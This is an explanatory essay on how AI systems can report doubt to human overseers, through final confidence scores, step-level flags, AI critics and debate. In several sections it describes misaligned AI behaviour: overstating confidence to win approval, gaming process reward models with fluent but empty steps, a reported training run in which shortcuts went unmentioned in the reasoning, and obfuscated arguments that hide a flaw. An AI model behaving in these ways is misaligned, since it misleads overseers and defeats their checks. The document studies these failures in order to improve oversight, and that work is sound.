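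Programmers also saw a mock-up with a single confidence score for the whole program, and they generally disliked it. One said that 80% and 90% would feel much the same, and another said they would throw away low-scoring code and rewrite it. Highlights without explanations also left some programmers unsure what to do, and one couldn't tell whether to delete the marked word, add something or replace the whole line. This supports giving a reason with each flag when the overseer has to fix the error.

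### Misplaced trust in unmarked steps

One of the programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Several others also took unmarked code to be correct. That assumption is reasonable with a spell checker, which compares every word with a dictionary, but a model can be wrong without any sign of doubt. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may think someone has checked the unmarked text. The risk is greatest with resampling, because it misses errors that the model makes every time.

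Flags also can't mark what is missing. In one task, the program had to write a number in base 7, and the AI's code added an extra 0 to the end of every result. The edit-based highlights marked that 0, and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in a case that the tests didn't cover. Three of nine programmers with these highlights submitted code with this error, compared with three of ten who saw the probability highlights and two of eleven who saw none. The edit-based highlights didn't clearly make the error more common, but the three in this group who made it submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other two groups. With so few people, this is only a hint that a useful flag can lead people to stop looking for errors too early.

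A missing step in a proof creates the same problem, because there is no sentence to flag. The model would have to flag the gap between two steps, and the reader would have to know that a flag can mark a missing step.

### Displays that show the reasoning

Showing the steps of an argument affects trust even when no step is flagged as doubtful. In an experiment reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Step-level flags therefore have to counteract a display that may already make readers less critical.

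The layout of the steps matters too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps in one of four formats, and had to say whether each was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Time per solution |
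|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time, with coloured key facts | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students did significantly better at both tasks with all three interactive formats than with ordinary text, but the time they took didn't differ significantly between formats. None of the formats stated any doubt, so the gain came entirely from making the steps easier to follow and compare with the question. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which makes the verdicts hard to interpret. The figures for locating the wrong step are better evidence, because students couldn't find it just by assuming there was one.

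Some visual aids help people confirm right answers more than they help them catch wrong ones. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link each step to the facts it uses from the question. People reached a verdict about 15 seconds faster with the highlights. They judged 84% of the right answers correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make answers look more accurate. These highlights mark support instead of doubt, but careful marking may reassure readers even when it marks doubt.

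*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) is the most direct comparison of final scores and step-level doubt. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no stated doubt, and another saw a single score for the answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. All four groups saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

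| Doubt shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of these forms of stated doubt improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the argument scores both lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

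The argument scores also reduced outside checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the group that saw no stated doubt, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people relied on the scores instead of checking the facts. The scores were a poor substitute because they came from the model's own stated confidence.

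The checking that remained was better targeted. People who saw the argument scores searched the web for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group with no stated doubt showed no significant difference between the two. The displays differed in design as well as detail, so the diagram itself may have caused part of the effect. The questions were also hard enough that searching didn't always help. One participant reported careful searches and high confidence but got only half the questions right.

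This experiment raises serious concerns about showing step-level doubt to the public, but it doesn't settle whether expert overseers would benefit from it. Its participants had no medical training, so they could rarely judge a flagged argument themselves. A mathematician can often test a flagged lemma. The budget example assumes a reader with that ability, and flags lose most of their value when the reader can't tell which ones are correct.

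### Flags raised by AI critics

An overseer can also get flags from a separate AI system that looks for errors in the work. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits a reasoning trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then checks facts by web search and logic with a formal solver. In a test on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the tool caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right.

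Flags that are usually wrong can still save time. If checking a flag takes as long as reading three steps, flags that are right 31% of the time are worth checking as long as fewer than about one step in ten is wrong. Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms because a reader may have to go back through the entire trace after a missed error, but needs only a short check to dismiss a false alarm.

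Sixteen people then tried the tool and rated its help in finding wrong steps at 6.25 out of 7. No comparison group worked without it, so the ratings don't show that it saved time or improved accuracy. One trace, about the 1977 New York Yankees, gave some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure", and later steps repeated them as facts without new evidence. A participant found where the doubt had disappeared by following the links between steps back from the answer. A reader who started with the later steps could easily have missed the doubt.

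AI critics do better on finished papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. A second GPT-5 reviewer tried to remove false alarms. The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%), leaving fewer than one false alarm per paper. The system could also propose correct fixes for about three-quarters of the mistakes it identified.

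However, it found only 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of their own papers. Its flags also didn't help in choosing which papers to open, because 99.2% of the papers had at least one. A further label, for errors that might affect a paper's results, applied to between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they had appeared. This label works more like a score for the whole paper, and an overseer would need it before the individual flags became useful.

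The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had a similar experience on a much smaller scale. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, which a co-author had already noticed. The theorem still seemed to hold, but some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

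Castillo-Ramirez values these flags mainly because they are quick to check. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas checking every proof in a paper could take weeks. In the budget example, a counterexample brings the effort needed for a check close to its minimum.

Five correct flags out of five are weak evidence of how often such flags are right. If only 83% were right, as in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, five correct flags in a row would still happen 40% of the time. Even at 55%, it would happen 5% of the time. The sample can't show how many errors the AI missed, because nobody checked the papers in which it found no mistake. Castillo-Ramirez warns against treating those papers as correct.

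Using several models as critics helps less than one might expect. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving promising AI arguments to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong, and then reading the arguments critically as well. Idrissi writes that the models' objections often save time, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. A specific objection is more useful than agreement because a mathematician can test it without trusting the model that raised it.

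## How can each form of stated doubt be gamed?

The example of the overseer with time to read 400 steps depends on a model's scores and flags staying as informative as they were when someone measured them. They may become less informative once training rewards the model for them. Training has a model try many responses and strengthens whatever produced the ones that earned the most reward. A habit of overstating confidence can therefore spread when it earns more reward than honest doubt, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

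### When an honest confidence score pays

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual result into a score. As *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains, the rule is proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if stating anything else always lowers their expected score.

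The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a model believes that its answer has a probability p of being right, and it states r. If the answer is right, the penalty is (1 − r)², and if it is wrong, the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Under the Brier score, a model that gives its answer a probability p of being right but states r has an expected penalty of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on r, so the expected penalty is lowest when r = p. A model that is 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.33 if it states 90%. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses the Brier score because misreporting can't improve the expected result.

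Other penalties that look sensible don't have this property. If the penalty is the distance between r and the result, a model that is 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.48 if it states 60% but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Accuracy isn't strictly proper either, according to *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), because it ignores how well calibrated the stated probabilities are.

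The overseer doesn't have to check every answer. If they check a random tenth of them, the expected penalty is a tenth as large, but the model still does best by stating r = p.

### Easy questions, imperfect judges and confident prose

The Brier score rewards honesty about a given answer, but a model that can choose which questions to answer can also improve its score by skipping those it is unsure about. If it honestly reports its confidence p, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is small when it is nearly certain. Suppose it is 95% sure on ten questions and 60% sure on ten others. Honest answers to all twenty have an average expected penalty of 0.144, and answering only the first ten cuts this to 0.048. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "conservative-refusal mode", in which an AI agent stays calibrated by taking only actions it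 is confident about. A designer can penalize abstaining, as the earlier threshold rule does in effect, but has to choose the size of the penalty.

The expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p), is also small when the model is nearly certain that its answer is wrong. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can give an answer it knows to be false, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Adding a point for each right answer solves this, because the expected total becomes p² and the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the same addition can fail with the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly stated with 50% confidence, then has an expected total of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero.

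The mathematics also holds only if someone knows the right answer. Research proofs have no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge them, and a model does best by stating the probability that the judge will approve. Suppose a proof is 60% likely to be right, and the judge approves every right proof and half of the wrong ones. The chance of approval is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so a model trained against this judge does best by stating 80%. That figure is calibrated to the judge's verdicts but is 20 percentage points higher than the probability that the proof is right.

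Many models also learn from graders who compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. The usual formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, is

P(grader prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two answers. If graders choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, its reward will be 0.41 higher, whether or not it is right. Lovén and colleagues state that reward models of this kind favour fluent answers. They also point out that the standard methods of preference training never compare stated confidence with results, so nothing in the training opposes overstatement.

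They did not themselves measure graders' preferences, however, and graders don't always punish caution. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. The preferred answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, while the rejected one is just "Jacob Zuma", a former president. We can't tell from this choice alone whether the caveat counted for or against the better answer.

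### When a high score wins approval

Overseers collect confidence scores in order to act on them, which gives the model a second reason to care about the number. Suppose the overseer releases only answers with a stated confidence of at least t, and release is worth a points to the model. A simplified version of the payoff that Lovén and colleagues study is

−(r − p)² + a if r is at least t, and −(r − p)² otherwise.

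A model gains by overstating its confidence whenever a is greater than (t − p)². If it is 60% sure and needs 70% for release, the squared gap is 0.01, so it gains by stating 70% if release is worth more than a hundredth of the largest possible Brier penalty. If the overseer checks just a tenth of the answers, release only has to be worth more than a thousandth of that penalty.

A model can overstate its confidence without planning to. Lovén and colleagues prove that any system that maximises this payoff will do so, and that evolutionary selection from a sufficiently varied population leads to the same result. Gradual training of a neural network also leads there under certain conditions. If the stated confidence varies at random between attempts, those that happen to clear the threshold earn more, and training raises the average. With a sharp threshold, a model that only tries statements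 close to its real belief can stay honest, because slightly overstating its confidence reduces accuracy without winning approval.

All five of the paper's predictions also held in an experiment with 540 configurations that picked the best of several responses. This experiment shows the effect of selecting responses, which is simpler than training a model.

An overseer has to check many answers to detect overstated confidence. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number required grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. If a model states 70% confidence but is right 60% of the time, a standard calculation gives about 100 checked answers to establish the difference, and roughly four times as many for a gap half as large.

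*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that an overseer who knows what approval is worth to the model can correct for the distortion by raising the bar. Suppose the overseer wants to release answers that are at least 70% likely to be right, and release is worth 0.04 to the model. They set the bar at 90%. A model that is exactly 70% sure would lose 0.2² = 0.04 by claiming 90%, which cancels the gain. A less confident model does better to be honest, and a more confident one does better to claim at least 90%, so the overseer releases exactly the answers they wanted. But the model now states 90% for every answer it is really 70% to 90% sure of, so the overseer can't use stated confidence to decide which of these to read first. And in practice, few overseers could say what approval is worth to a model.

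### The price of a flag

Suppose each flag costs a model f points and each error it leaves unflagged costs u points. If a step has a probability e of being wrong, a flag costs f and silence costs e × u on average. The model should flag the step only if

e > f / u.

If flags carry no penalty, a model scores best by flagging every step it doubts even slightly, which in a long argument could be all of them. If a flag carries the same penalty as an unflagged error, or if unflagged errors carry no penalty, the model scores best by never flagging anything.

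The best policy also depends on how the doubt is spread across the steps. Chain A, from the earlier comparison, has twenty steps that are each 2% likely to be wrong. Chain B has one step that is 32% likely to be wrong and nineteen that are each 0.1% likely to be wrong.

| Cost of a flag relative to an unflagged error | Flags in chain A | Flags in chain B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 20 | 1 |
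| 5% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A wide range of penalties per flag leads the model to flag exactly the right step in chain B, but no penalty produces a useful set of flags in chain A. With a 5% penalty, an honest model flags nothing in chain A, even though the chain has a 33% chance of containing an error. Its solution then looks the same as one from a model that hides its doubts. A final confidence score of 67% would distinguish the honest model.

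Developers may penalize or reward flags of doubt without meaning to. Graders who treat a flag as an admission of weakness will mark it down, while graders who give credit for sounding humble will reward flags regardless of where they appear.

### Flags on harmless steps

A developer can punish unflagged errors only by knowing which steps are wrong. Suppose the developer knows only that the final answer is wrong and gives credit for any flag in the solution. In the divisor example, where the model wrongly answers 4, it earns as much for flagging step 1, the correct statement that 4094 = 2 × 2047, as for flagging step 3, the false claim that 2047 is prime. Every rule that uses only the number of flags and the final answer has this problem, because moving a flag to a different step changes neither.

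The harmless flag on step 1 may even make readers more likely to accept the solution than a flag on step 3 would. A reader who checks step 3 will reject the solution, but one who checks step 1 will find it correct and may trust the rest more.

A developer can make honest doubt pay at every step by asking for a probability for each one and adding up the Brier penalties:

penalty = (p₁ − c₁)² + (p₂ − c₂)² + … + (pₙ − cₙ)²,

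where cᵢ is 1 if step i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The earlier proof applies to each term. But the developer now needs a verdict on every step. For 100 solutions of twenty steps, that means 2,000 verdicts instead of 100, and a program can't produce them by comparing answers with a key. As *ProcessBench* showed, even experts often disagree about which step is wrong. Someone also has to decide whether step 4 of the divisor solution counts as wrong, given that it follows correctly from a false step 3.

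Checking a few steps at random takes less work than checking them all, and it preserves the incentive to report doubt accurately as long as the model can't predict which steps will be checked. Using labels that take less work to produce can change which reports score best. If each step is labeled by whether continuations from it reach the right answer, the model scores best by stating its chance of reaching that answer from each point, which can be high even when the step is false.

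### Choosing what counts as a step

A model that divides its own work into steps can raise its score by dividing it differently. If the scoring penalizes each flag, the model can merge twenty steps into one long paragraph and cover every possible error with one flag. The reader then learns no more than from a single statement of doubt about the whole solution.

Splitting steps works better when the measure is the false-alarm rate. If four of twenty sound steps are falsely flagged, the rate is 20%, and adding sixty trivial, unflagged steps lowers it to 5%. In the example with 400 steps of reading time, the same drop tripled the number of errors the overseer found using flags alone. Here the drop doesn't help the reader, because the flags are the same and the solution is four times as long.

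The way a checker combines its step scores creates similar incentives. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show that adding m steps with an average score of s to k steps with an average score of v changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) × (s − v).

Suppose a checker gives the false step in the divisor solution 0.10 and the other five steps 0.95 each. The average is 0.81, and six more harmless steps at 0.95 raise it to 0.88. The minimum stays at 0.10 however many steps the model adds. Multiplying the scores instead favours an argument that the model has squeezed into fewer steps. Sun's step-checking agent avoided the problem by splitting each proof itself, so the proof's author could not choose where the steps began and ended.

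### Training against a step checker

Process reward models are separate from the model whose steps they flag, so that model can't influence them just by not stating its doubts. But it can learn to write steps that they score highly. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* with two kinds of open process reward model for maths, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

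They began by editing existing solutions. Changing only the wording nearly always moved the scores by less than 0.1, while changing the content had inconsistent effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen checker's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork checker's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the scores by 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. A checker whose score barely depends on the question is unlikely to catch a solution that answers the wrong question, as some of Aletheia's solutions to the Erdős problems did.

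They then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The checker's score was the only reward, so the model was not rewarded for correct answers.

| Checker that supplied the reward | Score during training | True accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
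| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence announcing that it would solve the problem |

The second result is an extreme case of a model protecting its score by saying nothing. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by the lowest score the Qwen checker gave any of its steps. This prevents a model from hiding a bad step among good ones, but it also gives full marks to a response that never starts solving the problem, because a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step.

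To find out what the Skywork checker had rewarded, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 with rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it can hardly reflect much better mathematics, because accuracy was near zero.

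Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these checkers detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. They argue that the checkers respond to local features, such as whether a sentence sounds right or contains an obvious mistake, and miss whether the argument as a whole is valid and makes progress. In the first test, style had seemed to hardly matter. Training evidently changed stylistic features that ordinary rewording doesn't, so a checker that looks robust on ordinary solutions may still fail once a model is trained against it.

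The problems were hard for the small model, so its accuracy was near zero throughout and had little room to fall. The experiment shows that step scores can climb to nearly perfect without any improvement in the answers, but it didn't test how much the same training would harm a strong model or what would happen if the reward also depended on the final answer.

### What a stress test can certify

A developer might respond by searching for a checker's weaknesses and repairing them before using it. Shihab and Afrin examined how much assurance this can give. They started with correct solutions and looked for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the checker's score. They sorted the failures into 25 types and recorded the worst example they found of each.

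In a run on 120 solutions to GSM8K word problems, averaging the Qwen checker's step scores produced 44 such failures, with a largest increase of 0.294. Using the lowest step score produced one. On the harder MATH problems, the average produced 41 failures and the lowest score produced 19, but the largest increase was only 0.020 with the lowest score, compared with 0.232 with the average. A second checker had hundreds of failures, none larger than 0.005, so the number of failures is not very informative without their size.

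It is tempting to think that if a developer has repaired 96% of the failure types, the worst remaining failure must be small. Shihab and Afrin prove that this doesn't follow. Suppose the developer has repaired a share ρ of the types so that none can raise the score by more than ε, and no other type can raise it by more than U. Then the average over all types of the largest possible increase is at most

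ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U,

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the types can exceed ε. But the worst failure can still be as large as U, because it may belong to a type that the search missed. They illustrate this with a simulation of 576 types in which the worst failure originally has size 1.

| Share of types repaired | Worst remaining failure |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

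The average is a reasonable guide if the checker will score only ordinary solutions. It is a much weaker guide during training, because training tends to favor whatever raises the score most.

A guarantee about the worst case also requires knowing how far any possible failure can be from one the developer has tested, and how quickly the size of a failure can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin put rough estimates of both into their formula for the real checker. Until the tests covered all 25 types, the formula gave a limit of 0.48, larger than any failure they had observed.

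Repairing the checker by training it further on the failures still helped. The share of test problems with a failure dropped from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the checker got better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones. However, the largest remaining failure was more than half as big as before, and the Brier score got worse, so a developer who repairs a checker this way would need to recalibrate it before reading its scores as probabilities. The failures used for training were all of one general kind, so the result doesn't show whether the repair would protect against other kinds.

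### When written reasoning carries a penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

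*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as those signs, every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention had risen from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the words would have thought the model was behaving much better.

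In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the difference. The pattern also fits a wider warning by Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

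The result carries over to stated doubt in one important respect. If training penalizes a statement but not the problem it describes, it can remove the statement and leave the problem. A model penalized for writing "I have not checked 2047" can avoid the penalty by checking 2047 or, more easily, by leaving out the sentence.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to penalties on doubt. A shortcut earns reward in itself, so the model could gain by continuing to take it, whereas an unchecked step helps only if the solution passes. The penalty also applied to the trace, while most penalties on doubt would apply to the written solution. The trace may still become harder to monitor, however. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected causes, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward.

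Hidden doubt would also be harder to detect than hidden shortcuts. Google could look for signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions and compare them with the reasoning. Unstated doubt leaves no such sign, and methods of estimating a model's internal confidence give conflicting results. If flags disappear during training, the model may have become more reliable or may have stopped stating its doubts, and only checking the steps could show which.

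### Which form is harder to game?

Where an answer key exists, the final confidence score is harder to game than step-by-step flags, because one quick comparison per question is enough to make honest reporting the best strategy. This advantage mostly disappears for research proofs. Someone has to check the steps to judge a whole proof reliably, and that work also provides the verdicts needed to score the flags, provided that anyone can find the flaw.

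A flag is also easier to test on its own. A reader can check a flagged step and learn whether the doubt was justified, but can't tell from a single answer that "70%" was dishonest. The overseer also has to check some unflagged steps, because testing only the flags would miss any errors the model didn't flag. The table assumes solutions of twenty steps.

| Form of doubt | Ways to game it | What makes honesty pay | Verdicts needed per solution |
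|---|---|---|---|
| Final confidence score | Overstate to win approval, or predict the judge instead of the truth | A strictly proper score and no other reward tied to the number | One, on the answer |
| Outcome-level abstention | Skip hard questions, or guess when errors are free | A fixed set of questions and a stated penalty for errors | One, on each answer given |
| Step-level flags | Flag everything, nothing or harmless steps, or redraw the steps | A strictly proper score for each step, with steps that the model doesn't choose | Twenty, or a few on steps chosen at random |
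| Scores from a step checker | Write in a style the checker favours, or avoid saying anything that could be wrong | A reward that also depends on the right answer or an independent check | One or more, in addition to the checker's scores |

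## What if nobody can find the weak step?

A step-level flag helps an overseer only if somebody can tell which step is doubtful. Some long arguments contain a fatal flaw that neither their author nor their critic can feasibly find. Researchers encountered these while testing an oversight method called AI debate, and call them obfuscated arguments.

### Debate and the flaw that stays hidden

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human decides who wins. The debaters narrow their disagreement until the critic is flagging a single step, which the judge can test without following the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value,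 the defender traces through the function, and the critic objects to a single call to a software library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can quickly look up.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They had changed the rules several times to stop evasive answers and shifting definitions, but a dishonest debater could still often support a false answer with an argument of many plausible steps in which the error was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could say only that each step had a small chance of containing the error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics problem they were studying.

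Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

The same trick is harmless with a small number. If 2047 weren't prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 45. So someone could argue that 2047 is prime because no prime up to 22 divides it and no prime from 23 to 45 does. Anyone who tries dividing by 23 will see at once that the second claim is false.

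Barnes and Christiano also give a method from formal logic that works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and argues for two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". The first step is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Splitting each step in a similar way doubles the number of steps but still leaves exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

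### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, exactly one of them is false, and nobody has any idea which. A reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 20% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 90 for a 90% chance. Truthful flags would mark every step as 1% doubtful, so they wouldn't help the reader decide where to start.

The flags also don't show that the argument is wrong, because the same hundred flags would be accurate for arguments that deserve very different levels of trust.

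| How the errors are related | Doubt about each step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false, in an unknown place | 1% | 0% |
| Each step can fail independently | 1% | 37% |
| One shared mistake would make every step false | 1% | 99% |

These figures follow from the earlier rules for combining steps, which allow anything from 0% to 99% here. A final confidence score distinguishes the three cases. In the first, the critic can honestly say that the conclusion is false, which no reader could work out from the separate flags.

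Flags could carry this information if each one gave the chance that its step was false, assuming all earlier steps were right. That chance would be 1/100 at the first step, 1/99 at the second and 100% at the last. Multiplying the steps' chances of being right would then correctly give zero for the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano had debaters condition their answers on earlier ones in this way so that linked doubts would combine correctly. But a reader who used the flags to decide where to look would check the last step, which has only a 1% chance of being the false one.

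### Why a sound argument can look the same

The final verdict is weak because the judge can't test it. A dishonest critic facing a sound argument of 100 steps can also claim that it has a flaw nobody can find. Whether the critic is honest or not, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, another who doesn't, and steps that nearly always turn out to be correct.

Checking a few steps doesn't help much. Suppose the judge initially thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have a single hidden flaw. If 20 checks find nothing wrong, the chance of a flaw drops only from 50% to 44%. It is still 33% after 50 clean checks and 9% after 90. If a critic could name the false step, one check would settle the matter. A critic who can't name it deserves only as much trust as their record on similar questions supports.

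A judge can't distrust all long arguments either, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that each already had about 30 claims when the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree of subclaims. At the ends of the branches, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

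They don't think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that people can check a proof about a primality test but can't feasibly search for factors, so a failure to find factors proves little. They found no equivalent sign in the physics arguments. An expert may sense that an argument takes a needlessly messy route, but can't easily justify that sense to a judge when it comes from having solved many similar problems.

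*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores one way to give the judge such a sign. The critic gives the other debater related problems with planted solutions. In the factoring case, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask the other debater to find them. If the debater fails, the judge learns that the debater's "I found no factor" is no evidence that none exists. According to the post, this works for some kinds of problem but not others.

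Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. That requires the argument to be short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Debating the doubt instead of the flaw

A newer method stops requiring the critic to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities. A debate in the corrected version goes as follows:

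1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states a probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that together decide it.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
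5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

The prover gains points for naming the right direction and loses them for naming the wrong one, in proportion to the estimator's error. In the last round, the human's judgement determines the size of the error. In earlier rounds, the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the subclaims imply, so the estimator can't doubt a claim while fully accepting the evidence for it.

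If a human can judge each step of the 100-step argument directly, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true and no chance to all 100 being true together. These probabilities are consistent, and they mean that there is one flaw in an unknown place. A prover that can't find the flaw either might pick a step and claim that 99% is too low. It would gain 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. Claiming that 99% is too high also averages to zero. In ordinary debate, a critic who can't find the flaw loses, but here a prover gains nothing from an obfuscated argument unless it can show that the doubt is misplaced.

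The estimator gives both forms of doubt that this reference compares, a 1% flag on each step and a final verdict of 0%, and explains how the two fit together.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two properties. One is completeness, which means that a prover with the right answer can win. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and splits the problem in a "stable" way, it earns at least a minimum reward on average, whatever the estimator does.

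Soundness means that a prover can't gain from wrong answers. For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator strategy that holds the prover's average reward to about the minimum guaranteed to an always-correct prover, multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 70% of the time would get about 70% of that minimum. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but it doesn't have to solve the subclaims, only give probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. Soundness holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable.

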